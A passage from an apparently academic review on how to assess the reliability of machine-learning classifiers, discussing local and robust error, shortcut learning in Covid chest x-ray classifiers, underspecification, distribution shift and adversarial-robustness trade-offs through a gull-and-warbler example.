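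The bound doesn't help with strict safety, which forbids even one nearby error. As t approaches zero, e/t grows without limit, and once t is no greater than e, the bound allows every input to exceed t. The bound also doesn't help with Pritchard's ban on errors in the very closest worlds, because it limits only the share of errors.

It also depends on the condition in step 4. If drawing nearby cases changes the mix of cases, the average of r(x) is the error rate on the new mix. Suppose no kind of case is more than c times as common in the new mix as in use. Then the average local error is at most c × e, and the share of inputs with a local error of t or more is at most c × e/t. But if the new mix includes cases that never turn up in use, such as photographs with random noise in every pixel, no value of c is large enough, and the classifier could be wrong about all of those cases and still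 have an error rate of zero in use.

### The same birds with different weights

For the background classifier, let the nearby cases be photographs of either bird against the same background. There are at least three ways to judge its 1,000 outputs.

- *Redraw the bird at its real frequency for that background.* Of the 500 birds on water, 25 are warblers, and of the 500 on land, 25 are gulls. Every photograph has a local error of 5%, which is also the error rate.
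- *Redraw the bird with equal chances.* Every photograph now has a local error of 50%. Warblers on water have gone from 25 in 1,000 to 250 in 1,000, so c is 10, and the average local error reaches its limit of 10 × 5%.
- *Apply the strict test.* Every photograph has a nearby case that the classifier gets wrong, so no output is safe and the robust error is 100%.

The three verdicts concern the same function and the same nearby photographs. They differ only in the weight given to the rare bird on each background, which is 5%, 50%, or enough to decide the verdict by itself. If only 100 birds in a million were on an unusual background, the local error at real frequencies would fall to 0.01%, but the other two verdicts would not change. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) describes a similar continuum of robustness measures in engineering, from average to worst-case performance.

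Software engineers have long argued for weighting faults by how often they cause failures in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Counting faults is therefore a poor way to predict failures. The strict test is in effect a search for faults, so it helps someone who wants to repair the classifier or protect it from an attacker, but it doesn't measure how often a user will get a false label.

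Real frequencies have a drawback too, because the error rate fixes only the average of r(x) and not how it is spread over the inputs. Suppose the bird-based classifier, which also has an error rate of 5%, makes all its mistakes on 100 blurred photographs, where it is right half the time whichever bird is there. Keep the background and the blur the same and redraw the bird:

| | Background classifier | Bird-based classifier |
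|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Local error at real frequencies | 5% for all 1,000 | 50% for 100, none for 900 |
| Average local error with equal chances | 50% | 5% |
| Robust error | 100% | 10% |

When local error is weighted by real frequencies and limited to 10%, the background classifier stays within the limit on every photograph, while the bird-based classifier exceeds it on 100. Lenient safety with real frequencies therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the background classifier. An objection would need equal weights, a strict test or a requirement about causes, such as Vandenburgh's. The bird-based classifier also has an advantage not shown in the table, because its user can see which photographs are blurred and check those labels herself.

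### Outputs that are too stable

The formula for robust error compares the label of the altered input with Y, the correct label of the original. This makes sense only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. If someone alters an image of a 3 until it shows a 5, the formula counts "5" as an error and "3" as correct. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) distinguish two standards in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. A classifier meets the *stability* standard if it gives every altered input the correct label of the original, and the *true-label* standard if it gives every altered input its own correct label.

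Engineers can sometimes prove that a classifier is stable. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) defines a certificate of robustness as a formal guarantee that the model predicts the same class for every alteration within a given distance. Such a certificate doesn't guarantee that the class is correct. Balcan and colleagues point out that a function that gives every input the same output always qualifies. Certificates that need less computation don't guarantee correctness either. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a quicker test to approve inputs and limits the average share of inputs that it approves even though an alteration has changed their label. This guarantee covers only changes of label, and it holds only on average, not for any particular input or group.

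Stability can make an output unsafe, since the same label may be false in a nearby case. Suppose we measure nearness by the distance in the certificate. If some input within that distance has a different correct label, the certificate guarantees that the classifier mislabels that input, so the original output is unsafe.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that a network's output can stay the same even when the content of an image changes. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains a score for each label and leftover information that doesn't affect the choice of label. They combined the scores from one photograph with the leftover information from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. To a person, the new image looked like the second photograph, but the network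 gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as it gave the first photograph. A similar attack worked on a standard network that can't run backwards.

A classifier with perfect accuracy can still miss changes that alter the correct label. In an artificial task, the same researchers trained a network to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one, and it classified 100% of them correctly. They could still move points from the small sphere to the large one without changing its output. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to use features that predict the label, but not to use all the features that matter. The background classifier is an extreme example, since its output stays the same whatever happens to the bird.

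Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training for stability makes this problem worse, and Tramèr and colleagues tested the claim on handwritten digits. They altered digits so that people would read them differently, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked 40 people to label the results. One of the networks they tested came with a proof that, for 87% of the standard test images, it would keep the correct label under any alteration of that size. Its results were as follows:

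| | Agreement with the original label | Agreement with people's new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 digits altered by a program | 96% | 63% |
| 50 digits altered by hand | Not reported | 12% |

The proof was correct, but it concerned the original labels, and many of the altered images had become different digits. When the program succeeded in changing the label people gave an image, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Five networks designed to resist small alterations agreed only 8% to 27% of the time.

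A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but it may be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every input with the same correct label as x is closer to x than any input with a different one. With such a distance and at least one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example. So developers can't expect to choose an aligned distance first and then use it to build the classifier.

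### Guarantees of truth

Balcan and colleagues propose a *robustly-reliable* learner, which guarantees that an output is true and not just stable. It starts from a set of candidate rules and assumes that one of them always gives the correct label. It discards every rule that gets a training example wrong and guarantees an output only where all the remaining rules agree.

Suppose we know that some cutoff in bill length separates warblers from the longer-billed gulls, but not where the cutoff is. The longest warbler bill in the training data is 2 cm and the shortest gull bill is 4 cm, so any cutoff between the two fits the data. All of these cutoffs label a measurement of 5 cm "gull", as they would any measurement above 4 cm. The learner therefore returns "gull" with a *reliability radius* of 1 cm. The label is correct as long as the assumption holds and nobody has altered the measurement by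 1 cm or more. For a measurement of 3 cm, some of the cutoffs give "gull" and others give "warbler", so the learner gives no guarantee. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other learner could guarantee a larger radius from the same assumptions and data.

The method deals well with the background classifier. Suppose there are two candidate rules, one that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background. If every gull in the training data is on water and every warbler is on land, both rules fit the data. They give different labels to a warbler on water, so the learner withholds its guarantee instead of confidently labelling it a gull. A single training photograph of a warbler on water would eliminate the background rule.

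However, a guaranteed output can be false if the list of candidates leaves out the correct rule. But if the list includes every function that a large neural network can compute, the rules that fit the training data will disagree about nearly every new photograph, and the learner will hardly ever give a guarantee. The researchers show that the guarantees can cover most inputs for simpler rules, such as a flat boundary between two classes, if the inputs have a suitably regular distribution. They also discuss how to extend the method to cases where no candidate is perfect. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding a small set of training examples that proves the correct label of a new input, even if some training labels are wrong.

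### Weighting local error by expected use

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) turn the averaging result into a way of estimating error rates. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the local error in each cell, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell turn up in use:

e = Σᵢ (probability of cell i in use) × (local error in cell i)

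They compare outputs with the correct label because a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but unreliable. To find the correct label for a whole cell, they use an earlier finding that images with different labels in standard datasets are some distance apart, so all the inputs in a small enough cell should have the same correct label.

For the background classifier, this means that gulls and warblers are always in different cells. Cells with gulls on water or warblers on land have a local error of zero, and the others have a local error of 100%. Since those others make up 5% of use, the average local error is again 5%. With the earlier choice of nearby cases, the local error was 5% everywhere, so the new choice has changed the spread of the local error but not its average.

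Zhao and colleagues tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells, and then in a simplified form on two collections of images:

| | Error on test set | Average local error, all cells equal | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small colour photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

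If the method worked perfectly and the test set matched the deployment distribution, the first and last columns would be about equal. Zhao and colleagues explain the differences by saying that the network for the points is robust while those for the images aren't. But their simplifications may also contribute. They assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which may not be true of real photographs, so the 23.4% is best read as an error rate on artificial variations. And when a cell contains no labelled example, they take the network's most common output there as the correct label, so the cell would have a local error of zero even if the network were always wrong there.

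The same weighting can guide the search for errors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that will rarely occur in use, and should look for those that are relatively likely to occur.

In the 2025 guide, Zhao defines local robustness differently, as the probability that a nearby input gets the same output as the original. Testers can measure this without knowing any correct labels. It also gives them a lower bound on the error rate if the nearby cases keep the correct label and the deployment distribution. Each output is then false with probability e, and whenever the two outputs differ, at least one must be false, so the output changes at most 2e of the time on average. If testers find that it changes 6% of the time, the error rate must be at least 3%. But a low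 rate of change doesn't establish a low error rate, because the classifier that always answers "dog" never changes its output. Some later work uses the correct label again. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, measures how often a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Zhao also noted that no benchmark for probabilistic robustness existed, and *PRBench* (2025) has since provided one.

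Testers can easily count local error twice. Zhao and colleagues summarise their 2021 approach with the conceptual equation "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness" (DL stands for deep learning). Taken literally, the equation would underestimate the accuracy of the background classifier. The classifier correctly labels about 95% of new photographs and about 95% of the cases near each one, weighted by how often they occur, so multiplying would give about 90%. But its users will get true labels 95% of the time, because the nearby cases are already among the new photographs. Zhao warns against this mistake in the 2026 article. Testers need to add local variation only if their sample leaves it out, for example if they test one tidy version of each photograph but users will take tilted ones.

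Recent successors apply the approach to large language models and focus on how much weight each kind of task gets. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated pattern of use. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of the paper's reading tests and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks were like the easier test and the rest like the harder one, the model would answer about 84% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would answer about 62% correctly.

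People rarely know the future mix of cases so exactly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems of several language models, estimates the chance of failure for each kind of task separately and then combines the estimates, treating the mix of tasks as uncertain. If somewhere between 5% and 20% of future birds will be on an unusual background, the background classifier's error rate will also be between 5% and 20%, and testing it on more photographs with the original mix won't narrow that range.

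## What experiments show about robustness and performance in use

A tester who doesn't know the future mix of cases can still test a classifier on cases unlike those in its test set, by collecting inputs from elsewhere or altering the ones she has. Researchers did both many times between 2018 and 2023. Their results show how many outputs a classifier with a good test score can still have that a small, relevant change would make false. The results are less clear about whether classifiers that cope well with altered inputs also do well on new data.

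### X-rays from two sources

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published classifiers that seemed to detect Covid in chest x-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the data explained this apparent accuracy. Many of the groups had taken all their Covid images from one source and all their other images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, predicted the label perfectly.

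They built a dataset of the usual kind, and a second one whose images all came from one region of Spain:

| | Images without Covid | Images with Covid |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from scientific papers and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a program that labelled every image in Dataset I "no Covid" would be right 99.6% of the time. The researchers instead used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen Covid image scores higher than a randomly chosen image without Covid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

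On held-out images from the dataset that supplied their training images, the classifiers scored 0.992 for one dataset and 0.995 for the other. On images from the dataset they hadn't trained on, the scores were 0.76 and 0.70. DeGrave and colleagues say that half of the predictive performance was lost, which is about right if one measures from 0.5, the score for guessing. (An announcement by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, says that accuracy fell by half, but AUC doesn't measure accuracy.)

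The researchers had expected Dataset II to cause less trouble, since its images came from similar places, but classifiers trained on it also did badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler classifiers showed the same drop. Differences in what the labels meant might also have explained it. Covid images in scientific papers probably show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of Covid in it.

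### Altering the x-rays

To find out what the classifiers were using, the researchers first mapped the pixels that most affected each score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

They then trained networks to turn x-rays without Covid into images that resembled Covid x-rays, and vice versa. The classifiers reliably gave these counterfactual images the opposite label. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that this means the networks had changed features the classifiers used.

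The networks altered the lettering and the image borders, but they also clouded or cleared the lungs, as the disease or recovery from it would. A classifier may be correct to change its label when the lungs change, so the changed labels don't show that the original outputs were unsafe.

Editing by hand separates the two kinds of change, because the tester can leave the lungs alone. DeGrave and colleagues published three examples, with scores that convert to these probabilities of Covid:

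| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covid image given the side marker from an image without Covid | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Image without Covid given the side marker from a Covid image | About 1 in a million | 49.75% |
| Image without Covid with the shoulders moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random patch lowered the Covid image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the score of the image without Covid more than the marker did.

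These are large effects for details that have nothing to do with the lungs. Yet if the classifier returns "Covid" whenever the probability exceeds 50%, none of the three labels changes. The examples show that irrelevant details influence the score, but not that they cause a false output in a nearby case. With a cutoff of 40%, the second edit would produce a false "Covid". The safety of an output can therefore depend on where a hospital sets the cutoff as well as on what the network has learned.

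The study is Vandenburgh's leading example, although he reverses one detail. He writes that extra space above the shoulders was associated with Covid, whereas in the study the Covid patients' shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the image. His argument doesn't depend on this. A more important difference is that he imagines a detector that works reasonably well in practice, while the real ones did poorly on images from elsewhere. A reliabilist can reject a classifier whose AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.70 without using the safety condition. The study supports Vandenburgh's claim that a classifier can score highly on a test while relying on the wrong features, but it doesn't show whether users should distrust a classifier that relies on them and stays accurate.

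### Shortcuts that work in other hospitals

Some shortcuts carry over to new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the x-rays had passed through the body, and these networks worked well on both datasets. If more men than women have Covid in both datasets, a classifier can do better than chance on each by using sex to predict Covid. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease. They also warned that testing at another hospital can fail to expose a shortcut.

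In the Allen School announcement, DeGrave describes a system that recognises that a patient is elderly and infers that Covid is more likely. He says that this shortcut "is not wrong per se", but that a physician wouldn't expect it. The inference has the same form as blaming the Blue Bus company because of its market share. Older patients may be more likely to have Covid, but this patient's x-ray would show an old person whether or not she had it. Reliabilists and Vandenburgh disagree about this kind of evidence, and a good score at a second hospital can't settle their disagreement.

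An earlier study shows how much a classifier can gain from knowing where an image came from. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on x-rays from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They tested each one on new images from the same source and on images from elsewhere:

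| Trained at | AUC on images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The classifier trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their patients combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's when the researchers tested each group separately. Those separate scores were about the same as those of the classifiers trained at one hospital, so much of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was more common at one of them, and a trivial program that ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

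For example, suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have pneumonia in the first and 10 in the second, and a classifier ranks every patient in the first hospital above every patient in the second. Of the 310 patients with pneumonia, 97% are in the first hospital, while 59% of the patients without it are in the second. Counting ties as half, the AUC is about 0.78, even though the ranking uses no information about the patients' lungs. The score would hold up for new patients from the same two hospitals, but the ranking doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them, because all the patients there get the same rank. For her, the relevant range of inputs is her own hospital's patients, which fits Buijsman's view that an average over a wide range can mislead. A reliabilist can say the same by taking her hospital as the place of use.

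Better data can remove some shortcuts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), researchers built networks, called "detectives", that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. The detectives could separate Covid images from the rest in COVIDx, a popular collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, a Spanish collection related to the source of the Covid images in Dataset II. This suggests that much of the harm comes from pairing one collection's Covid images with another's healthy ones.

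Haynes found that networks first trained on other chest x-rays lost less performance on new Covid datasets, and relied less on areas outside the lungs, than networks first trained on everyday photographs. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that adding data alone doesn't always help, and that shortcuts aren't limited to Covid or to one network design.

### Equal scores from different classifiers

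Another difficulty, DeGrave told Physics World, is that research groups usually publish instructions for making a classifier instead of the classifier itself. Because training involves chance, the same instructions can yield "a whole range of models". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when such models have equal test scores.

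A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data. Duede cited this possibility as a reason not to rely on past success alone, and the experiments show that underspecification is common in practice.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar problem, in which using a shortcut improves a classifier's score on the training data. In a study they cite, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor's decision to draw a mark can reflect things that aren't in the photograph, so a classifier can't get the best possible score on that data without using the ink. If this problem were the only reason classifiers fail in use, classifiers trained in the same way should all develop the same fault.

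To test this, the researchers trained classifiers for images, medical scans, language and health records. Within each area, the classifiers differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. CLN Stat, a laboratory medicine newsletter, reports that they compared 50 models trained by the same process. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but diverged under stress tests, which use deliberately chosen inputs. Two of the affected procedures, for photographs of retinas and of skin, were designed for real use. The spread between models is the important result, because if all of them had got worse by the same amount, the data alone could have been responsible.

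D'Amour and colleagues used three types of stress test. Each would expose the background classifier:

| Stress test | Example with birds | Result for the background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified: score groups separately | Birds on their usual background, then the others | 100% and 0% |
| Shifted: score a different mix | Each bird equally often on water and on land | 50% |
| Contrastive: compare altered versions of one input | Swap the bird and keep the background | Same label for all 1,000 pairs |

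The three tests match three positions in the dispute fairly well. Buijsman wants to know how a classifier performs on inputs like the one at hand. This is a question about groups, and the Gender Shades audit he relies on was a stratified test. A reliabilist who defines reliability as a propensity over a range of cases can use a shifted test to widen the range. Only a contrastive test can show what would have happened to a particular output, and it is relevant to safety only if the alteration changes the correct label. Many contrastive tests instead make a change that should not affect the correct label.

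The results are evidence against inferring a classifier's reliability from its test score alone. Reliability can still be defined as the share of outputs that are true, because classifiers that diverge under a shifted test have different shares over the wider range of cases. But the results suggest that a reliabilist should assess the individual network rather than the procedure that trained it. Suppose five networks from one training procedure are right 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 65% of the time in a new hospital. The procedure averages 80%, but the hospital has installed only one of the five, and its doctors need to know how reliable that one is.

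D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers who want safe outputs can favour classifiers that rely on sensible features without losing any performance on held-out data. If two classifiers are equally accurate on that data, but one relies on the bird and the other on the water, developers can choose the first without losing accuracy.

### Artificial changes and natural ones

A developer who wants to know how a classifier will do in a new place can't always get images from there, so she may add blur or noise to the images she has and test it on those. This is useful only if classifiers that handle artificial changes also tend to handle natural ones, such as a new camera or a new hospital. But Grote and colleagues describe a definition on which robustness is always relative to a particular kind of change, so a classifier that is robust to one kind may not be robust to another.

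In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Classifiers that were robust to artificial changes often had little or no advantage under natural shifts. Most techniques for making classifiers robust didn't help with natural shifts either. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap between the original and shifted data.

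A better classifier will usually do better everywhere, so researchers needed a way to separate robustness from general quality. They used effective robustness, the amount by which a classifier's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. If classifiers with an ordinary accuracy of 75% typically get 60% on the shifted data, one that gets 65% has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

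In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) later compared accuracy under two natural shifts with accuracy on mildly corrupted images, for each of three practical tasks. The corruption was artificial. The first task was recognising 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras, with test pictures from cameras that hadn't supplied any training data. The second was classifying land use in satellite images from later years than the training images. The third was detecting breast cancer in tissue samples from new hospitals.

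A classifier's performance on one shift partly predicted its performance on another, but its ordinary accuracy was a better predictor. So a developer choosing between such classifiers would learn more from the ordinary test score than from tests with artificial changes. This is evidence for the reliabilist's practice of testing on representative data, and against the assumption that any counterfactual test will predict performance in use. It isn't evidence against the safety condition, because blur and noise are a poor sample of what could easily have happened, and defenders of safety never claimed otherwise.

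### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier's accuracy on familiar data is often an excellent guide to its accuracy on shifted data. When they plotted one against the other for many classifiers, the points lay close to a straight line for a wide range of shifts, once the axes were suitably scaled. Corso and colleagues saw the same pattern for animals and land use. But in the cancer task, classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar data did very differently at the new hospitals, an exception that Miller and colleagues had also found.

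Classifiers on a line of this kind keep their ranking after the shift, but not their accuracy. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 75% on ordinary data to 60% on shifted data, and another's falls from 90% to 78%. The second is the better choice on both, but its error rate rises from 10% to 22%, so its users will get more than twice as many false labels after the shift as they expected from the test score.

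The line also doesn't follow from the mathematics of error rates. On an even mix of birds and backgrounds, the background classifier falls from 95% to 50% while the bird-based one stays at 95%, so a plot that included both couldn't form a line. The pattern depends on the networks people have trained and the shifts those networks have encountered. It fails where networks with equal scores rely on different features, which underspecification makes possible on any task. The exception involved new hospitals, which also caused problems for the Covid classifiers, and this may not be a coincidence.

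The trend gives a reliabilist good reason to prefer the classifier with the higher test score on tasks where researchers have checked that the trend holds. It doesn't show whether a particular true output is safe, because every classifier on the line could be using the background to some extent, as long as those with higher scores also lose less accuracy when the background changes.

### Five measures of reliability

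Corso and colleagues then asked how different kinds of good performance go together. They assembled more than 500 classifiers, 234 from earlier work and 287 of their own, and scored each from 0 to 1 on five measures:

- *Ordinary accuracy* on held-out data.
- *Robustness to distribution shift*: accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts.
- *Adversarial robustness*: accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy, when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 3 on a scale of 255.
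- *Calibration*: how well the classifier's confidence matches its success, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.
- *Detection of foreign inputs*, such as a satellite image given to a classifier of animals.

For most pairs of measures, a classifier's score on one explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The researchers conclude that designing for one measure doesn't ensure good results on the others, so developers have to test each separately. There were some exceptions. On all three tasks, classifiers that were more robust to shift also tended to be better calibrated, mainly among those that had started from networks trained on other data.

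This finding is compatible with the close link between accuracy before and after a shift, because Corso and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio, which divides out ordinary accuracy. If every classifier kept exactly 80% of its accuracy, accuracy after the shift would rise in exact proportion to ordinary accuracy, but every classifier would have the same robustness score of 0.8.

The independence is also partly a result of the method. Before comparing measures, the researchers grouped the classifiers by training technique and subtracted each group's average, which removes any tendency of a good technique to raise several scores at once. Some techniques did raise several scores. The best classifiers made by combining several others had an average across the five scores about 0.12 higher than the best ordinary classifiers. Starting from a network trained on other data, or adding altered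 copies of the training images, raised the average by about 0.08. So the five measures are largely independent among classifiers made in similar ways, but a developer can improve several of them by changing how she makes the classifier.

The average itself can mislead. A classifier that scores 0.95 on four measures and 0.05 on adversarial robustness averages 0.77, as does one that scores 0.77 on all five. The first is probably the better choice for a hospital that keeps strangers away from its x-rays, but a website that accepts pictures from anyone should probably use the second. Corso and colleagues weighted the measures equally, but they say the weights should depend on the application.

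None of the five measures assesses safety. The artificial corruptions and the attacks are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, and the natural shifts bring in different images. No test replaced the animal in a picture with another animal. The study therefore supports a claim that every position can accept, that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal everything a user may care about. It doesn't show which other properties a classifier needs before it should be called reliable.

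### The cost of resisting attacks

Corso and colleagues also found a weaker, negative link between ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had given a theoretical reason for it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where they proved that in some settings no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

Their construction can be illustrated with a classifier that tells gulls from warblers. Each input contains one strong clue, which indicates the right bird 95% of the time and which small alterations can't change. It also contains 400 weak clues, each a number that averages 0.2 for gulls and −0.2 for warblers, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the mean of all 400 has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the gulls' average is four standard deviations above zero. A classifier that answers "gull" when the mean is positive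 and "warbler" otherwise is wrong about three times in 100,000.

If an attacker can change each weak clue by up to 0.4, he can lower them all to make a gull's look just like a warbler's, and the classifier is then wrong almost every time. The attack has no effect on a classifier that uses only the strong clue, but that classifier is never more than 95% accurate.

Mixing the two methods doesn't help much. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier must get at least four fifths of these right to keep its errors within 1%. It does so by following the weak clues over the strong one. After an attack, a gull with a correct strong clue looks exactly like a warbler with a misleading one, so the classifier gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Of the cases where the strong clue is correct, the classifier is right after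 an attack in at most one fifth, or 19% of all cases.

The proof shows only that the conflict can arise. In the experiments of Corso and colleagues, training on attacked images was the only technique that consistently made classifiers much more resistant to attack. On the animal pictures, it lowered ordinary accuracy and tended to make classifiers handle other shifts worse. On the other two tasks, its effect on shifts was inconsistent.

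The result is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' suggestion that, among classifiers with equal scores, a developer can pick the one with more sensible habits without losing accuracy. In the example with 400 weak clues, however, the fragile features carry information that the robust one lacks, so a classifier that ignores them makes more errors.

Anyone who demands a low robust error has to consider this loss of accuracy. A reliabilist whose classifier will never be attacked can choose the more accurate one. Vandenburgh can agree, because he asks only for robustness to the shifts that people expect where they use the classifier. The result is more awkward for anyone who counts every small alteration as a nearby case, since a more accurate classifier may then have fewer safe outputs.

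### When to ignore the background

Veitch and colleagues (2021) defined a more selective kind of robustness in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature, while keeping everything unrelated to it the same, would not have changed the output. For example, a bird classifier is counterfactually invariant to the background if its label never changes when a tester keeps the bird and changes the background.

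Changing the background is a different test from swapping the bird. The background classifier fails both, because it changes its label when only the background changes and keeps its label when only the bird does. Invariance to the background removes at most one source of error. Like stability, it can't replace safety or accuracy, since a program that labels everything "gull" is also invariant.

A classifier that ignores the background copes better when backgrounds shift, because they don't affect its score. Suppose such a classifier correctly labels 98% of gulls and 92% of warblers. If half the birds are gulls, it is 95% accurate, whether the gulls are on water, on land or in a car park. Its accuracy can still change when something other than the background changes. It rises to 97.4% if gulls become 90% of the birds, and it may fall if the new photographs are blurrier.

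Developers often can't make the altered images they would need to test invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues showed that invariance also produces patterns in ordinary data, and that which pattern to look for depends on what causes what. In photographs, the kind of bird causes the image's appearance, so an invariant classifier should label gulls "gull" equally often on water and on land, provided that the background doesn't affect how the birds look. The background classifier labels them "gull" 100% of the time on water and never on land. If the features cause the label instead, as when the text of a review determines how helpful readers find it, this comparison may be the wrong one. Passing the right comparison still doesn't prove invariance, since errors on individual images can cancel out.

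Ignoring the background can also waste information. Compare the bird-based classifier, which gets half of the 100 blurred photographs wrong, with a mixed classifier that goes by the bird when it is clear and by the background when it is blurred:

| Birds on their usual background | Background only | Bird only | Bird, or background if blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
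| 5% | 5% | 95% | 90.5% |

The mixed classifier is more accurate than the invariant one, which ignores the background, as long as at least half of the birds are in their usual places. Invariance is useful only if the birds' habits might reverse, or if nobody can say how much they will change. A reliabilist should therefore want it in some settings but not others. Vandenburgh has a reason to want it wherever the birds are, because a label based on the water doesn't put the user in a position to know which bird is there. But while the birds keep to their habitats, a user of the invariant classifier gets ten times as many false labels.

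Such methods have also had mixed results in practice. Corso and colleagues tested several techniques that use group information, such as which hospital an image came from, to stop a classifier from depending on it. These techniques were designed to improve robustness to distribution shift, but they didn't do so consistently.

### From test sets to use

None of these experiments measured a classifier's performance in use. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the Covid classifiers was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed Covid with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the classifiers, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. Tests on data from a new place are the best substitute these studies offer, but they can fail to predict performance in use.

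A classifier can do well on an external test and still fail in use, as the ink marks show. Suppose doctors have photographed 1,000 skin lesions, of which 200 are cancerous, and have drawn ink around 180 of the cancerous lesions and 40 of the harmless ones. A classifier that responds only to ink correctly labels 180 cancers and 760 harmless lesions, so its accuracy is 94%. Doctors at other hospitals also mark suspicious lesions, so an external test could give the same figure. But in practice the classifier is used before a doctor has judged the lesion, when there is no ink, so it labels every lesion harmless and misses all 200 cancers. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the marks would be absent once the classifier is part of the diagnosis.

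A contrastive test would have exposed the problem, since removing the ink from a photograph of a cancer changes the label to "harmless". In this case, a counterfactual test predicts performance in use better than a second hospital's data does, because the tester changes the same feature that deployment will change. A reliabilist can accept this without changing her theory, because the deployment distribution contains the photographs without ink. But she has to know how the clinic works to see that, since she can't learn it from the test score.

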